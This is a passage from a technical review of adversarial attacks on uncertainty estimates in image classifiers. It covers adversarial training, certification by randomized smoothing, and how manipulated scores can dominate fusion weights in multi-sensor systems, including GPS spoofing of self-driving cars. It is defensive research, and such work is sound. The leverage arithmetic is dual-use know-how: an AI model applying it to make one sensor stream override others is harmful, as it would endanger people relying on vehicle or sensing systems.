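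Obadinma and colleagues tested an ensemble that averaged the probabilities of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They built underconfidence perturbations against the transformer alone. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble's average confidence fell from 0.920 to 0.708 with the black-box attack and to 0.637 with PGD. Its calibration error under PGD was only 0.048, which means that accuracy had fallen almost as far as confidence, so the attack no longer kept the labels intact. They did not measure disagreement between the two networks.

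The ACE results for dropout combine attacks that make the model look more certain with attacks that make it look less certain. In their later study, Ledda and colleagues attacked only the entropy of single networks and left epistemic scores such as variance to future work.

Evidential networks have a slope of their own. If all the evidence supports one class and the output function is exponential, the vacuity u = K/(K + e^o) changes with the raw output o at the rate

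du/do = −u(1 − u)

A push of a given size therefore raises vacuity more than it lowers it when vacuity starts below 0.5, and the opposite is true above 0.5. In tests by Kopetzki and colleagues, making familiar images look unfamiliar did more damage to the evidential network than making unfamiliar images look familiar, but the other three Dirichlet models showed no consistent pattern.

More recent work on evidential networks doesn't separate attacks that raise uncertainty from attacks that lower it. Pandey and colleagues attacked the label and measured how the vacuity changed. The 2026 attack by Sournac and colleagues targets the evidence, but it looks for the perturbation that distorts the Dirichlet parameters most, whether that adds or removes evidence.

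## Can training or certification protect the scores?

Adversarial training makes a network's labels much harder to change and keeps its uncertainty scores fairly informative under attacks that target the labels. But the tests of the most promising recent method did not include an attack on the scores themselves. Certification can guarantee that a score stays within known limits, but those limits are usually too wide to be useful at the perturbation budgets where attacks succeed. Computing them can also take 100,000 passes through the network for each input.

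### Why robust labels don't guarantee a robust ranking

Adversarial training solves a min-max problem. It looks for weights θ that keep the average loss low under the most damaging perturbation of each training image:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

This loss is computed separately for each image, whereas a ranking compares images. Suppose network A misclassifies two of five attacked images and is least confident about those two, while network B misclassifies only one but is most confident about it. B is more accurate, at 80% against 60%. But an operator who accepts only the three most confident predictions gets no errors from A and one from B. Averaged over the five coverage levels, AUGRC is 0.12 for A and 0.20 for B.

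Adversarial training makes confidence harder to move. One of the four attacks by Emde and colleagues raised an ordinary ResNet50's calibration error to 47.2%, but raised an adversarially trained one's only from 9.0% to 11.6%. The worst of the four raised the adversarially trained network's error to 13.5%. The benefit is clearer here than in the tests of ACE against AdvProp. But the adversarially trained network is less well calibrated on clean images, because it is underconfident. Raising its confidence everywhere cut the calibration error to 0.9%.

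### A benchmark of adversarial training methods

Sournac and colleagues tested how well adversarially trained networks decide which predictions to reject. They compared six existing methods with their own, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), using the same networks, training budget and four kinds of data augmentation, with three training runs each. The existing methods were:

- **AT**, the standard method, which minimises the loss on attacked images.
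- **TRADES**, which minimises the loss on clean images and penalises differences between the clean and attacked outputs.
- **AT-AWP and TRADES-AWP**, which also perturb the network's weights during training.
- **IKL-AT**, which resembles TRADES but measures the difference between outputs in another way.
- **TRADES-EMFF**, which adds evidence from several sets of features.

The table gives results for a large network on CIFAR-10 with basic augmentation. The attack is AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, and all values are multiplied by 100.

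| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Failure AUROC, clean | Failure AUROC, attacked | AUGRC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 85.1 | 51.6 | 86.8 | 97.5 | 12.3 |
| AT-AWP | 85.3 | 53.6 | 85.1 | 96.6 | 11.6 |
| TRADES | 84.5 | 52.9 | 79.9 | 93.0 | 12.8 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9 | 55.9 | 81.0 | 93.9 | 11.3 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0 | 56.2 | 81.4 | 93.2 | 11.3 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 85.0 | 50.4 | 80.1 | 93.2 | 14.0 |
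| EV-AT | 88.2 | 55.4 | 85.7 | 97.0 | 10.7 |

Several methods raised accuracy under attack but made the ranking worse. IKL-AT gained 4.6 points of accuracy under attack over AT, but its failure AUROC fell by about four points on attacked images and five on clean ones. Averaged over the four augmentations and over clean and attacked images, its accuracy was higher than AT's (69.9% against 68.1%), but its AUGRC was slightly worse (8.00 against 7.85).

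AUGRC mixes the number of errors with their ranking. For an error rate r,

AUGRC = r²/2 + r(1 − r)(1 − AUROC)

For AT under attack, the first term contributes 11.7 of the 12.3. Most of the score therefore reflects the errors themselves, so AUGRC is a poor way to compare ranking unless the accuracies are similar.

Sournac and colleagues write that uncertainty no longer separates right from wrong predictions under attack, but the failure AUROCs in their tables are higher under attack than on clean images. AutoAttack is probably the reason. Its standard software returns an image unchanged if it fails to flip the label, so the test compares wrong predictions on attacked images with right predictions on clean ones.

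The ranking is worse under PGD, which perturbs every image. With Cutout augmentation, AT's AUGRC was 12.2 under AutoAttack and 15.5 under 100-step PGD. AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack, so PGD probably left at least as many correct answers. If it did, the formula gives AT a failure AUROC of at most 0.84 under PGD, compared with 0.97 under AutoAttack. An AUROC of 0.84 would still be far better than a random ranking.

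### How evidential adversarial training works

EV-AT trains an evidential network to keep the logarithms of its Dirichlet parameters, ηₖ = ln αₖ, stable under attack. The softmax of these logarithms gives the expected probabilities, so they behave much like logits. Unlike logits, they also determine the Dirichlet sum S, so keeping them stable also limits how much an attacker can inflate all the evidence at once.

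Each training step has three parts:

1. Compute η for the clean image.
2. Start from a random point within the budget and use PGD to increase D(η, η′), a measure of the difference between η and the attacked image's η′.
3. Update the weights to reduce L_EV + β · D(η, η′).

L_EV is an evidential loss on the clean image that combines the negative logarithm of the true class's expected probability with the penalty on wrong-class evidence. The alignment loss is the second term, and β sets its weight.

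Lemma 1 gives the reason for using logarithms. If no ηₖ changes by more than ρ, then

e^(−ρ) ≤ α′ₖ/αₖ ≤ e^ρ,  e^(−ρ) ≤ S′/S ≤ e^ρ,  e^(−2ρ) ≤ p̄′ₖ/p̄ₖ ≤ e^(2ρ)

Each parameter αₖ changes by a factor between e^(−ρ) and e^ρ, and so does their sum S. The expected probability p̄ₖ = αₖ/S therefore changes by a factor between e^(−2ρ) and e^(2ρ), because αₖ and S can change in opposite directions.

In the earlier three-class example, an attacker raised the evidence from (2, 0, 0) to (20, 0, 0). This raised the first parameter from 3 to 21, so ρ must be at least ln 7, or 1.95. If training had held ρ to 0.1, the parameters' sum could have risen from 5 to at most 5.5, and the vacuity could have fallen from 0.60 to no lower than 0.54.

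The lemma bounds the effect of a given ρ but not ρ itself. Training makes the change in η small for the perturbations that PGD found on training images. A stronger attack on a new image may produce a larger change.

Even a small change can affect decisions near a threshold. Sournac and colleagues also bound how much the entropy can change when probability moves between classes. With ten classes, moving 5% of the probability can change the entropy by up to 0.31 nats.

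### What the tests of EV-AT leave out

On CIFAR-10, EV-AT improved on TRADES-AWP, the best existing method. Averaged over augmentations and over clean and attacked images, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 71.8% and AUGRC fell from 7.68 to 6.52. EV-AT also beat IKL-AT on Tiny-ImageNet, but on CIFAR-100 with basic augmentation, IKL-AT was more accurate under attack (30.8% versus 27.8%) and had the better AUGRC.

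Much of EV-AT's advantage over standard AT comes from making fewer errors. In three of the four augmentation settings on CIFAR-10, AT had the higher failure AUROC, averaged over clean and attacked images. EV-AT compares better with the other methods, because it keeps most of AT's ranking quality while matching or nearly matching those methods' accuracy under attack.

The evidential loss seems responsible for this. When Sournac and colleagues replaced it with ordinary cross-entropy but kept the alignment loss, the failure AUROC fell from 83.6 to 79.9 on clean images and from 95.9 to 93.1 on attacked ones. The alignment loss is also essential, since accuracy under AutoAttack was below 1% without it.

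The attack on η during training made less difference. Replacing it with an ordinary label attack left accuracy almost unchanged and improved AUGRC slightly, from 6.67 to 6.38. But the test attacks, AutoAttack and two versions of PGD, all try to change the label and do not target the entropy or the evidence, so the benchmark did not test whether training against evidence attacks protects against them.

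A direct test would run several hundred PGD steps to lower the entropy of wrong predictions and raise the entropy of correct ones. Robustness to the attack used in training is not enough, because longer attacks defeated the ensembles trained for diversity. The closest existing evidence comes from Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, whose uncertainty attacks still shifted the gap between confidence and accuracy in adversarially trained networks.

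### Restoring uncertainty in CLIP

CLIP is an image model that classifies an image by comparing it with a short text description of each candidate class and picking the closest match, so it doesn't need training on a fixed list of classes. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP on 16 data sets with three label attacks and a budget of 1/255. On most of the data sets, all three attacks lowered both accuracy and predictive entropy, so the model's measured uncertainty fell as its errors increased.

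Their remedy also aligns Dirichlet distributions. It sets the parameter for class k to

αₖ = exp((cos θₖ + 1) / 0.07)

where cos θₖ is the similarity between the image and the description, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then train CLIP's image encoder on attacked images with two goals. The attacked image should match the right description, and its Dirichlet distribution should stay close to that of the clean image.

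The table gives average accuracy over the 16 data sets, in per cent, with AutoAttack at 1/255.

| Version | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.5 | 0.5 |
| Trained to match the right description only | 43.8 | 28.7 |
| Also aligning softmax probabilities | 45.1 | 28.8 |
| Also aligning Dirichlet distributions | 54.2 | 30.6 |

Dirichlet alignment recovered about half of the clean accuracy lost to basic adversarial training. It also largely restored the expected pattern of higher entropy on attacked images than on clean ones. Lu and colleagues found a lower calibration error than with existing methods in a test with a perturbation budget of 2/255, and the uncertainty scores were better at identifying mistakes.

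The benefits didn't extend to satellite photographs or tissue samples. Under PGD, accuracy on satellite photographs was 3.0%, compared with 11.9% for the version trained only to match descriptions. On tissue samples it was 30.4%, compared with 46.9%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to how much these images differ from the natural photographs CLIP learned from, which leaves less useful structure to preserve.

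The evidence values are poor measures of the amount of information, since a single parameter can reach about 2.6 trillion with this formula. To get usable epistemic scores, Lu and colleagues had to compress the values and use a different temperature. They tested several strong attacks, but all of them targeted the prediction, so it is unknown how easily an attacker could lower the restored entropy.

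### What a certified confidence promises

Certification proves that no perturbation below a certain size can have a given effect, whereas a defence that has survived every attack tried so far may still fail against the next one. The leading method for large networks is randomized smoothing, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) applies to labels. Randomized smoothing adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and takes the class the network predicts most often. A small perturbation barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change only a small share of the predictions.

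If the winning class gets at least a share p of the votes, the label cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius R is 0.32. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the original network. Because p is an estimate from random samples, the guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, typically set at 0.1%.

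A large radius doesn't imply high confidence, because a vote of 51% confidence counts as much as one of 99%. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, therefore average the softmax scores of the noisy copies and certify that average. If the average score for a class is c, a perturbation of length R can move it only within these limits:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − R/σ) ≤ new score ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) + R/σ)

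The table shows the limits for one right and one wrong prediction with σ = 0.25.

| Length of perturbation | Right prediction at 0.90 can fall to | Wrong prediction at 0.60 can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.99 |

The right prediction is guaranteed to stay ranked ahead only for perturbations shorter than about 0.13. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of that length changes each value by about 0.6/255. Both scores still have certificates at a length of 0.25, but these no longer guarantee the ranking a system needs to reject errors first.

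These limits assume the worst possible pattern of scores behind each average. Kumar and colleagues get tighter limits by looking at the whole distribution of scores:

1. Run the network on 100,000 noisy copies and record each score.
2. For a series of increasing thresholds s₁, s₂, …, find the share of copies that score at least that much, and subtract about 0.006 for sampling error. Call the results q₁, q₂, ….
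3. Compute the lower limit Σⱼ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(qⱼ) − R/σ), with s₀ = 0.
4. Search for the largest R at which this limit stays above the required confidence.

Suppose that every noisy copy scores exactly 0.55. Limits based on the average alone guarantee a score above 0.5 only up to a radius of 0.03, because the same average could in principle come from half the copies scoring near 1 and the rest near 0. The full distribution rules this out, and without sampling error the radius would be infinite. In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the method that uses the full distribution certified considerably more images at a given radius than the one that uses only the average.

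Kumar and colleagues point out that their method does not guarantee calibration. It can certify a network's high confidence just as easily when the network is wrong as when it is right.

### Certifying a whole set of predictions

Emde and colleagues extend these certificates from single scores to calibration. They start with predictions whose labels cannot change within the chosen radius and whose confidences have known lower and upper limits. From these they compute the worst possible Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The score is worst when the confidence of every right prediction is at its lower limit and that of every wrong one is at its upper limit.

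For the two predictions in the table above, the clean Brier score is (0.1² + 0.6²)/2, or 0.19. At a radius of 0.25, it could rise to 0.48, almost twice the score of 0.25 that a system would get by giving every prediction a confidence of 0.5.

The expected calibration error is harder to bound, because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel out. Suppose an attacker can move the confidence of a right prediction between 0.60 and 0.70 and that of a wrong one between 0.55 and 0.65. The Brier score is worst when the right prediction is at 0.60 and the wrong one is at 0.65. With bins 0.1 wide, both then fall in the same bin and the calibration error is 0.125. Moving the wrong prediction down to 0.55 puts it in a separate bin and raises the error to 0.475.

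Finding the worst case therefore means choosing both a bin and a confidence for every prediction. Emde and colleagues do this with a numerical solver, which gives an approximate certificate rather than a strict bound. They also train networks on these worst cases and report that this training can improve certified calibration.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Kopetzki and colleagues used smoothing to certify whether a Dirichlet model treats an image as familiar or unfamiliar. They chose a differential entropy threshold on validation data to turn the score into a yes-or-no decision, then certified that decision as they would a class label. They used CIFAR-10 images as the familiar inputs and SVHN house numbers as the unfamiliar ones.

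The table gives their results for the evidential network with σ = 0.5. Each percentage is the share of images that the smoothed model classified correctly with a certificate.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Mean radius | SVHN | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.1% | 0.14 | 94.3% | 0.59 |
| On images with random noise | 63.9% | 0.98 | 85.6% | 0.81 |
| On label attacks | 2.4% | 0.09 | 100.0% | 0.55 |
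| On uncertainty attacks | 1.0% | 0.11 | 99.8% | 0.62 |

Greater protection for one kind of image meant less for the other. Which kind was better protected varied between models. PriorNet with ordinary training, for example, certified every CIFAR-10 image but no house-number images. Kopetzki and colleagues conclude that high robustness on both is hard to achieve.

But a high percentage on only one dataset doesn't show that a detector works. A detector that labels everything unfamiliar scores 100% on the house numbers and 0% on CIFAR-10, for an average of 50%. The evidential network averaged 54% with ordinary training and 50% with training on uncertainty attacks. Training on noisy images raised the average to 75%, so some of the apparent trade-off comes from testing networks on noise that was absent from their training data.

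Even after noise training, the smoothed evidential network wrongly classified 34.2% of the CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar and certified those answers. Kopetzki and colleagues call such cases worse than adversarial examples, because the certificate guarantees that the answer stays wrong throughout the certified radius.

### Costs compared with attack budgets

Certificates measure the size of a perturbation by its Euclidean length, while most attack budgets limit the change to each pixel value separately. The table converts these budgets to Euclidean length, assuming that the attacker changes every value by the full amount and that ImageNet images are 224 by 224 pixels.

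| Attack | Budget | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, ImageNet | 0.0005 per value | 0.19 |
| Attacks on Dirichlet models, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in total | 0.50 |
| Stabilizing attack on ensembles, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 1.74 |
| ACE, ImageNet | 0.005 per value | 1.94 |

With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, the label radius cannot exceed about 0.95, even if every copy gives the same answer. Smoothing can therefore cover the weakest ACE attack and, for some inputs, the attacks on Dirichlet models. Doubling σ raises the limit to about 1.9, but the extra noise hides detail that the network needs to classify clean images.

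Computation time is the other obstacle. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the method's main weakness, and proposes stopping sampling once there are enough samples to decide the result. A network that processes 10,000 images per second would need ten seconds to certify one input with 100,000 noisy copies, which is far too slow for a moving car.

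EV-AT adds no computation at prediction time, and its 200 rounds of training take about 20 hours, a third less than TRADES-AWP. It lowers clean accuracy somewhat. On CIFAR-10 it reached 87% to 88%, while Feng and colleagues' dropout network reached 94.1% with standard training and a different architecture.

EV-AT withstands label attacks at perturbation sizes that defeated ordinary evidential networks. With perturbations limited to a Euclidean norm of 0.5, its accuracy on clean images and its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 83.0%. Since clean accuracy can't exceed 100%, its accuracy under attack was at least 66%. Kopetzki and colleagues attacked an ordinary evidential network with PGD at the same radius, and its accuracy was 11.5%.

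## Which scores are least safe as fusion weights?

Variance is probably the least safe score when a system weights each stream by the inverse of its variance. An attacker who brings one stream's variance close to zero gives that stream almost all the influence. The evidence from an evidential network carries a similar risk. Softmax confidence is at least as easy to change, but a weight proportional to it is bounded because confidence cannot exceed 1. These conclusions rest mainly on the arithmetic of the fusion formulas, because direct attacks on fusion weights are very rare.

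### Moving the score and moving the weight

Suppose that a system combines two streams and that a fixed formula g turns each stream's score s into a raw weight. The first stream's share of the influence is

w = g(s₁) / (g(s₁) + g(s₂))

A perturbation δ of the first stream's input changes this share in two stages:

dw/dδ = (dw/ds₁) · (ds₁/dδ)

The last factor, how far the score moves per unit of perturbation, depends on the network, and attack studies measure something close to it. The other factor, dw/ds₁, is the formula's leverage, or how far the share moves per unit of score. It can be calculated from the formula without an experiment.

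Fusion depends on the level of a score as well as its order, so the Brier scores that Galil and El-Yaniv report are a better guide here than AURC. Their version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors of all the class probabilities. At a budget of 0.0005, their attack raised it from 0.336 to 0.562 for one ResNet50 and from 0.317 to 0.449 for an ensemble of five. For MobileNetV2, it rose from 0.386 to 0.671 with plain softmax and to 0.669 with thirty dropout passes. At this budget, the ensemble's probabilities moved less than the single network's, while dropout made no real difference.

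The three rules below are illustrations with invented scores, chosen to show leverage on its own.

### Weights proportional to confidence

The simplest fusion rule weights each stream in proportion to its softmax confidence. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, a clean stream gives the right class 0.9 and a second stream is undecided at 0.5. The second stream's weight is 0.5/1.4, or 0.36. If an attacker makes that stream completely confident in the wrong class, its weight rises to 1.0/1.9, or 0.53.

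No attack can do better than this, because a two-class confidence always lies between 0.5 and 1. With K classes the minimum is 1/K, so the ratio between the two raw weights can change by at most a factor of K.

The attack still changes the decision, lowering the fused probability of the right class from 0.76 to 0.43. With fixed equal weights it would have fallen to 0.45, so nearly all the harm comes from the false prediction rather than the weight. A second clean stream at 0.9 would raise the fused probability to 0.58 and restore the right answer.

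The drawback of low leverage is that the weights also do little to remove a broken stream. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) shows this without an attacker. It tested three systems, switching off one data type at a time. In the Reddit-based system, which combines text with tabular data, losing the text raised the error rate to 45.0%, with or without confidence gating. The best single data type would have given 29.4%. Gating didn't help because the degraded stream's confidence stayed high.

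### Inverse variance

Many systems give each stream a raw weight of 1/v, where v is the stream's variance. These weights give the combined estimate the smallest possible variance if the variances are accurate and the errors are independent, but an attack makes the variances inaccurate.

Two streams that both have a variance of 10⁻² each have half the influence. The table shows what happens as an attacker lowers the variance of one. The last column assumes that every clean stream gives the right class 0.9 and that the attacked stream gives it zero.

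| Variance of the attacked stream | Its share against one clean stream | Clean streams needed to outvote it |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.50 | 2 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.99 | 126 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.9999 | 12,501 |

The two lower values are the orders of magnitude that Ledda and colleagues reached at 8/255 against networks trained with dropout and against five-member ensembles. They defined their attacks with such uses in mind, since a downstream module rather than a person may use the score, but they didn't test a fusion system.

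If the clean stream has a variance of 10⁻², dropout's higher variance gives the attacked network only about one percentage point less influence than the attacked ensemble would have. The difference is much larger if the clean stream also has very low variance. At a clean variance of 10⁻⁶, the attacked ensemble would get half the influence and the attacked dropout network only 1%.

A network can also predict its own variance, as in Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021), *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*. Their system makes several predictions from one image, for example from its edges and from a greyscale copy. Each network outputs s, the logarithm of its expected error scale, and the system weights its prediction by

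exp(−2s)

Lowering s by 2.3 multiplies the raw weight by 100, enough to raise a share from 0.50 to 0.99. Exponential evidence is similarly sensitive to modest changes in a raw output.

Raising uncertainty is usually easier than lowering it, but raising a clean stream's variance can give an attacker less influence over the fused result. With two classes, the variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25, so a clean stream's variance that starts at 10⁻² can rise at most 25-fold. The other stream's share of the weight would then be 0.96.

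Adding a constant τ to every variance before inverting it limits how much weight an attacked stream can gain. If the attacked stream has zero variance and a clean stream has a variance of 10⁻², the attacked stream gets 0.92 of the total weight with τ = 10⁻³ and 0.67 with τ = 10⁻². The constant also reduces the weight of a sensor that really is much better than the others.

### Dempster's rule for evidential streams

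Evidential networks usually combine their outputs with a rule from Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of pooling evidence from several sources. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Multi-View Classification*, apply a reduced form of it to "views", meaning sensors or sets of features that describe the same object. Each view's evidence gives a belief in every class:

bₖ = eₖ / S

The beliefs and the vacuity u add up to one, and Gao and colleagues describe the vacuity as an explicit "I don't know". The rule combines views A and B as follows:

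bₖ = (bₖᴬ bₖᴮ + bₖᴬ uᴮ + bₖᴮ uᴬ) / (1 − C),  u = uᴬ uᴮ / (1 − C)

C is the conflict, the sum of the products of beliefs in different classes. Dividing by 1 − C removes the conflict and rescales the rest to sum to one.

Suppose there are three classes. An attacked view has 100 units of evidence for a wrong class, and a clean view has 10 units for the right one.

| | Belief in the wrong class | Belief in the right class | Vacuity |
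|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked view | 0.971 | 0 | 0.029 |
| Clean view | 0 | 0.769 | 0.231 |
| Fused result | 0.885 | 0.088 | 0.027 |

When only one view has low uncertainty, the fused prediction depends on that view alone. Han and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it is sensible if the other view comes from a camera with a dirty lens. But it also lets an attacker who creates enough evidence in one view override the others.

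The fused vacuity is lower than that of either view, even though the two views strongly disagree. A system that hands over to a human when the fused vacuity is high would therefore continue without handing over. The conflict C is 0.747, so an operator who monitored it could detect the disagreement, which the fused vacuity doesn't reflect.

Rewriting the rule in terms of evidence explains both results. Dividing each fused belief by the fused vacuity gives

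1 + eₖ/K = (1 + eₖᴬ/K)(1 + eₖᴮ/K)

If the views support different classes, one of the brackets is always 1, and the fused result has 100 units of evidence for one class and 10 for the other. The fused evidence is never less than the sum of the views' evidence, so adding a view never raises the vacuity.

Views that agree do better, because Dempster's rule multiplies their brackets. Two clean views with 10 units each produce 53 units together, and three produce 241. The attacked view outweighs two clean views but not three, and four would outweigh it even if it had 1,000 units. Dempster's rule is much safer than inverse variance in this respect, provided the clean views are independent. If the attacked network has an exponential output, though, the attacker needs to raise the raw output by only about 1.5 more to overcome each additional clean view.

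Other ways of combining evidence don't remove the problem. Adding the two views' evidence gives the same result in this example. Averaging it gives 50 units against 5, so the wrong class still leads ten to one.

### Evidence has no common scale

Even without an attacker, 100 units of evidence from one network may not mean the same as 100 from another, because training doesn't fix the scale. In a small experiment, Zhang, Xu and colleagues gave the same input features to networks of different depths and got clearly different uncertainties (*Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?*, 2026). *Enhancing Testing Time Robustness for Trusted Multi View Classification in the Wild* (2025) also reports that the size of the estimated uncertainty depends heavily on the data in each view and on how far training has gone.

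This helps an attacker who can choose which stream to perturb, because a network that already produces large amounts of evidence starts with more weight than the others.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues replace weights based on each view's own uncertainty with weights from a router, a separate network that examines all the views together and assigns each one a weight πᵢ. On ordinary data, this reduced the average calibration error by 8.27 percentage points. But the fused evidence is still the weighted sum Σ πᵢeᵢ. If an attacked view has 1,000 units of evidence and a weight of 0.1, it contributes 100 units, while a clean view with 10 units and a weight of 0.9 contributes 9. The router would have to reduce the attacked view's weight to below 0.01 for the clean view to contribute more.

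Across the three rules, an unbounded score gives an attacker more influence over the fusion weights, even if the score is no easier to move. The formula matters as much as the score, because softmax confidence c is bounded, but the bound no longer protects the weights if an engineer uses 1/(1 − c) as the raw weight. If the clean stream's confidence is 0.9, raising c from 0.5 to 0.9999 increases the attacked stream's share of the total weight from 0.17 to 0.999.

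### Attacks on systems that combine several streams

Tests of complete fusion systems are rare. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against systems that use sensor fusion. The survey also gives reasons to expect fusion to help. An attack that removes an object from the LiDAR data fails if the camera still detects the object, and attackers rarely know a vehicle's exact sensors and algorithms.

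Han and colleagues tested their method, TMC, by adding Gaussian noise to half the views. TMC performed well because it tended to assign high uncertainty to the noisy views. But random noise is a weak test of a fusion weight, because the noise isn't optimised to produce evidence.

*Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative attack on evidential fusion. The attack perturbed only one randomly chosen view of each input, using ten PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. It used the model's gradients to attack the prediction and had no separate objective for the fusion weight. It could still change the weight, since false evidence for a class also lowers the vacuity.

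The table gives the percentage accuracy of six published methods and the paper's own method, RDML. PIE is a set of 680 photographs of the faces of 68 people, with three views. The averages cover all six data sets in the study.

| Method | How it combines the views | PIE, clean | PIE, attacked | Average, clean | Average, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMC | Dempster's rule | 91.9 | 17.8 | 78.3 | 29.3 |
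| ETMC | TMC with an extra view that joins all the others | 93.8 | 40.3 | 81.0 | 50.5 |
| ECML | evidence, with a rule for conflicting views | 93.7 | 41.6 | 81.7 | 36.3 |
| TMNR | evidence, corrected for wrong training labels | 89.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 | 43.8 |
| QMF | uncertainty-aware weights | 88.8 | 18.8 | 80.9 | 24.2 |
| PDF | weights from predicted confidence | 90.9 | 11.3 | 82.4 | 19.2 |
| RDML | Dempster's rule, after cleaning each view | 97.8 | 89.0 | 85.9 | 72.5 |

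An attacked view lowers accuracy far more than a missing one. When Han and colleagues removed one PIE view, TMC's accuracy was between 84.1% and 89.6%, depending on which view was removed. With one view attacked, it was 17.8%. The two results come from separate studies, but both used the same three kinds of features and started from almost the same clean accuracy. Two clean views were enough to identify most of the faces, but the attacked view overrode them.

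Under attack, ECML's reported uncertainty on PIE also fell, even though its accuracy dropped by more than half. Wang and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found the same vulnerability and attributed it to the difficulty of judging the quality of an attacked view.

On average, the four existing evidential methods did better than QMF and PDF, the two that use other kinds of confidence. That seems to contradict the argument about leverage, but the methods also differ in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fusion formula.

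The attack may also have been too weak. Adversarial training cut ETMC's accuracy on attacked PIE images from 40.3% to 1.5%, which is hard to explain unless the attack missed many working perturbations of the original network. RDML's accuracy on PIE rose from 89.0% to 94.3% when the perturbation budget grew from 8/255 to 0.1. This rise suggests a weakness in the attack, such as the overshooting seen with ACE or the zero gradients that a ReLU output can produce, although Wang and colleagues interpret it as a sign of RDML's strength.

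The setting is also artificial because the three PIE views are different sets of features computed from one photograph, and the attack directly changes only one set. Altering the photograph would change all three. The test fits an attacker who has tampered with one processing pipeline better than one who has put a sticker on a road sign.

RDML separates each view into clean and adversarial features, tries to repair the adversarial ones, and then uses attention to suppress whatever it can't repair. Removing the separation step reduced accuracy on attacked PIE images from 89.0% to 5.4%, while removing the attention reduced it only to 87.8%. Most of the protection therefore came from cleaning the input rather than adjusting its influence.

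### Other fusion systems under attack

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) supports the finding that clean streams don't automatically protect a system. It reports that an attack on any one source can defeat standard fusion models, and that a three-source model doesn't necessarily beat a single-source model under the same attack. Its defence trains the fusion step to detect the source that disagrees with the others, so a source's weight depends on that agreement rather than on its own score. An attacker would then need to perturb more than one source or make the false reading consistent with the rest.

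*Dynamic ensemble selection based on Deep Neural Network Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) keeps Dempster's rule and changes the training. It combines several networks' outputs on the same image, and trains the networks on 20-step PGD attacks with a budget of 0.03. The goal is for the networks with low uncertainty to be right on attacked images, since the rule gives them the most influence, while those with high uncertainty are allowed to be wrong. This is a sensible target, but it only helps if a stronger attack can't make one of the fragile networks look certain.

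Yeo and colleagues tested their inverse-variance system with an iterative form of FGSM. It was more robust than a conventional deep ensemble, and they report that the uncertainty output did not add a vulnerability. This may be because all the system's predictions come from the same perturbed image, so an attacker can't corrupt one prediction and have it outweigh clean ones. Training the networks to report high uncertainty on distorted images may also have helped. The result is the best evidence against the worry about inverse variance, but it doesn't cover a system with separate sensors, where an attacker can perturb one stream and leave the others clean.

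An attack on vehicle navigation shows that one input can take over such a system. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) sent false GPS signals to the software that combines GPS with other sensors to locate a self-driving car. Fusion usually limited the damage, but in some periods the false GPS dominated the position estimate, and the software began to reject the other sensors as faulty because they disagreed with it. These periods were unpredictable, so they designed an attack that waits for one and then exploits it. This kind of software gets its uncertainties from a statistical filter rather than a neural network, but the same feedback could occur with a neural network's scores.

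*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) begins to fill the gap for road vehicles. It attacks five representative camera-radar systems and describes itself as the first systematic evaluation of its kind. It found the systems brittle when one sensor is wrong or the two contradict each other. Its recommendations include better-calibrated uncertainty and checks that the sensors agree. The agreement checks look more useful against an attacker, because calibration fitted on clean data gave little protection in the tests of temperature scaling.

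### Comparing the four scores

No published study appears to have tested all four scores under one adaptive protocol. Galil and El-Yaniv tested softmax, dropout and ensembles; Ledda and colleagues tested dropout and ensembles; and Kopetzki and colleagues tested only Dirichlet models. The results in the table are therefore not strictly comparable.

Unmarked results come from Galil and El-Yaniv, who used ImageNet and limited the change to each pixel value. An asterisk marks results from Ledda and colleagues, who used CIFAR-10 and the same kind of limit. A dagger marks results from Kopetzki and colleagues, who also used CIFAR-10 but limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The last row follows from the formulas.

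| | Softmax confidence | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble | Evidential network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget at which the ranking is no better than random | 0.13/255 | 0.13/255 | between 0.13/255 and 1.3/255 | length 0.5, or about 2.3/255 per value† |
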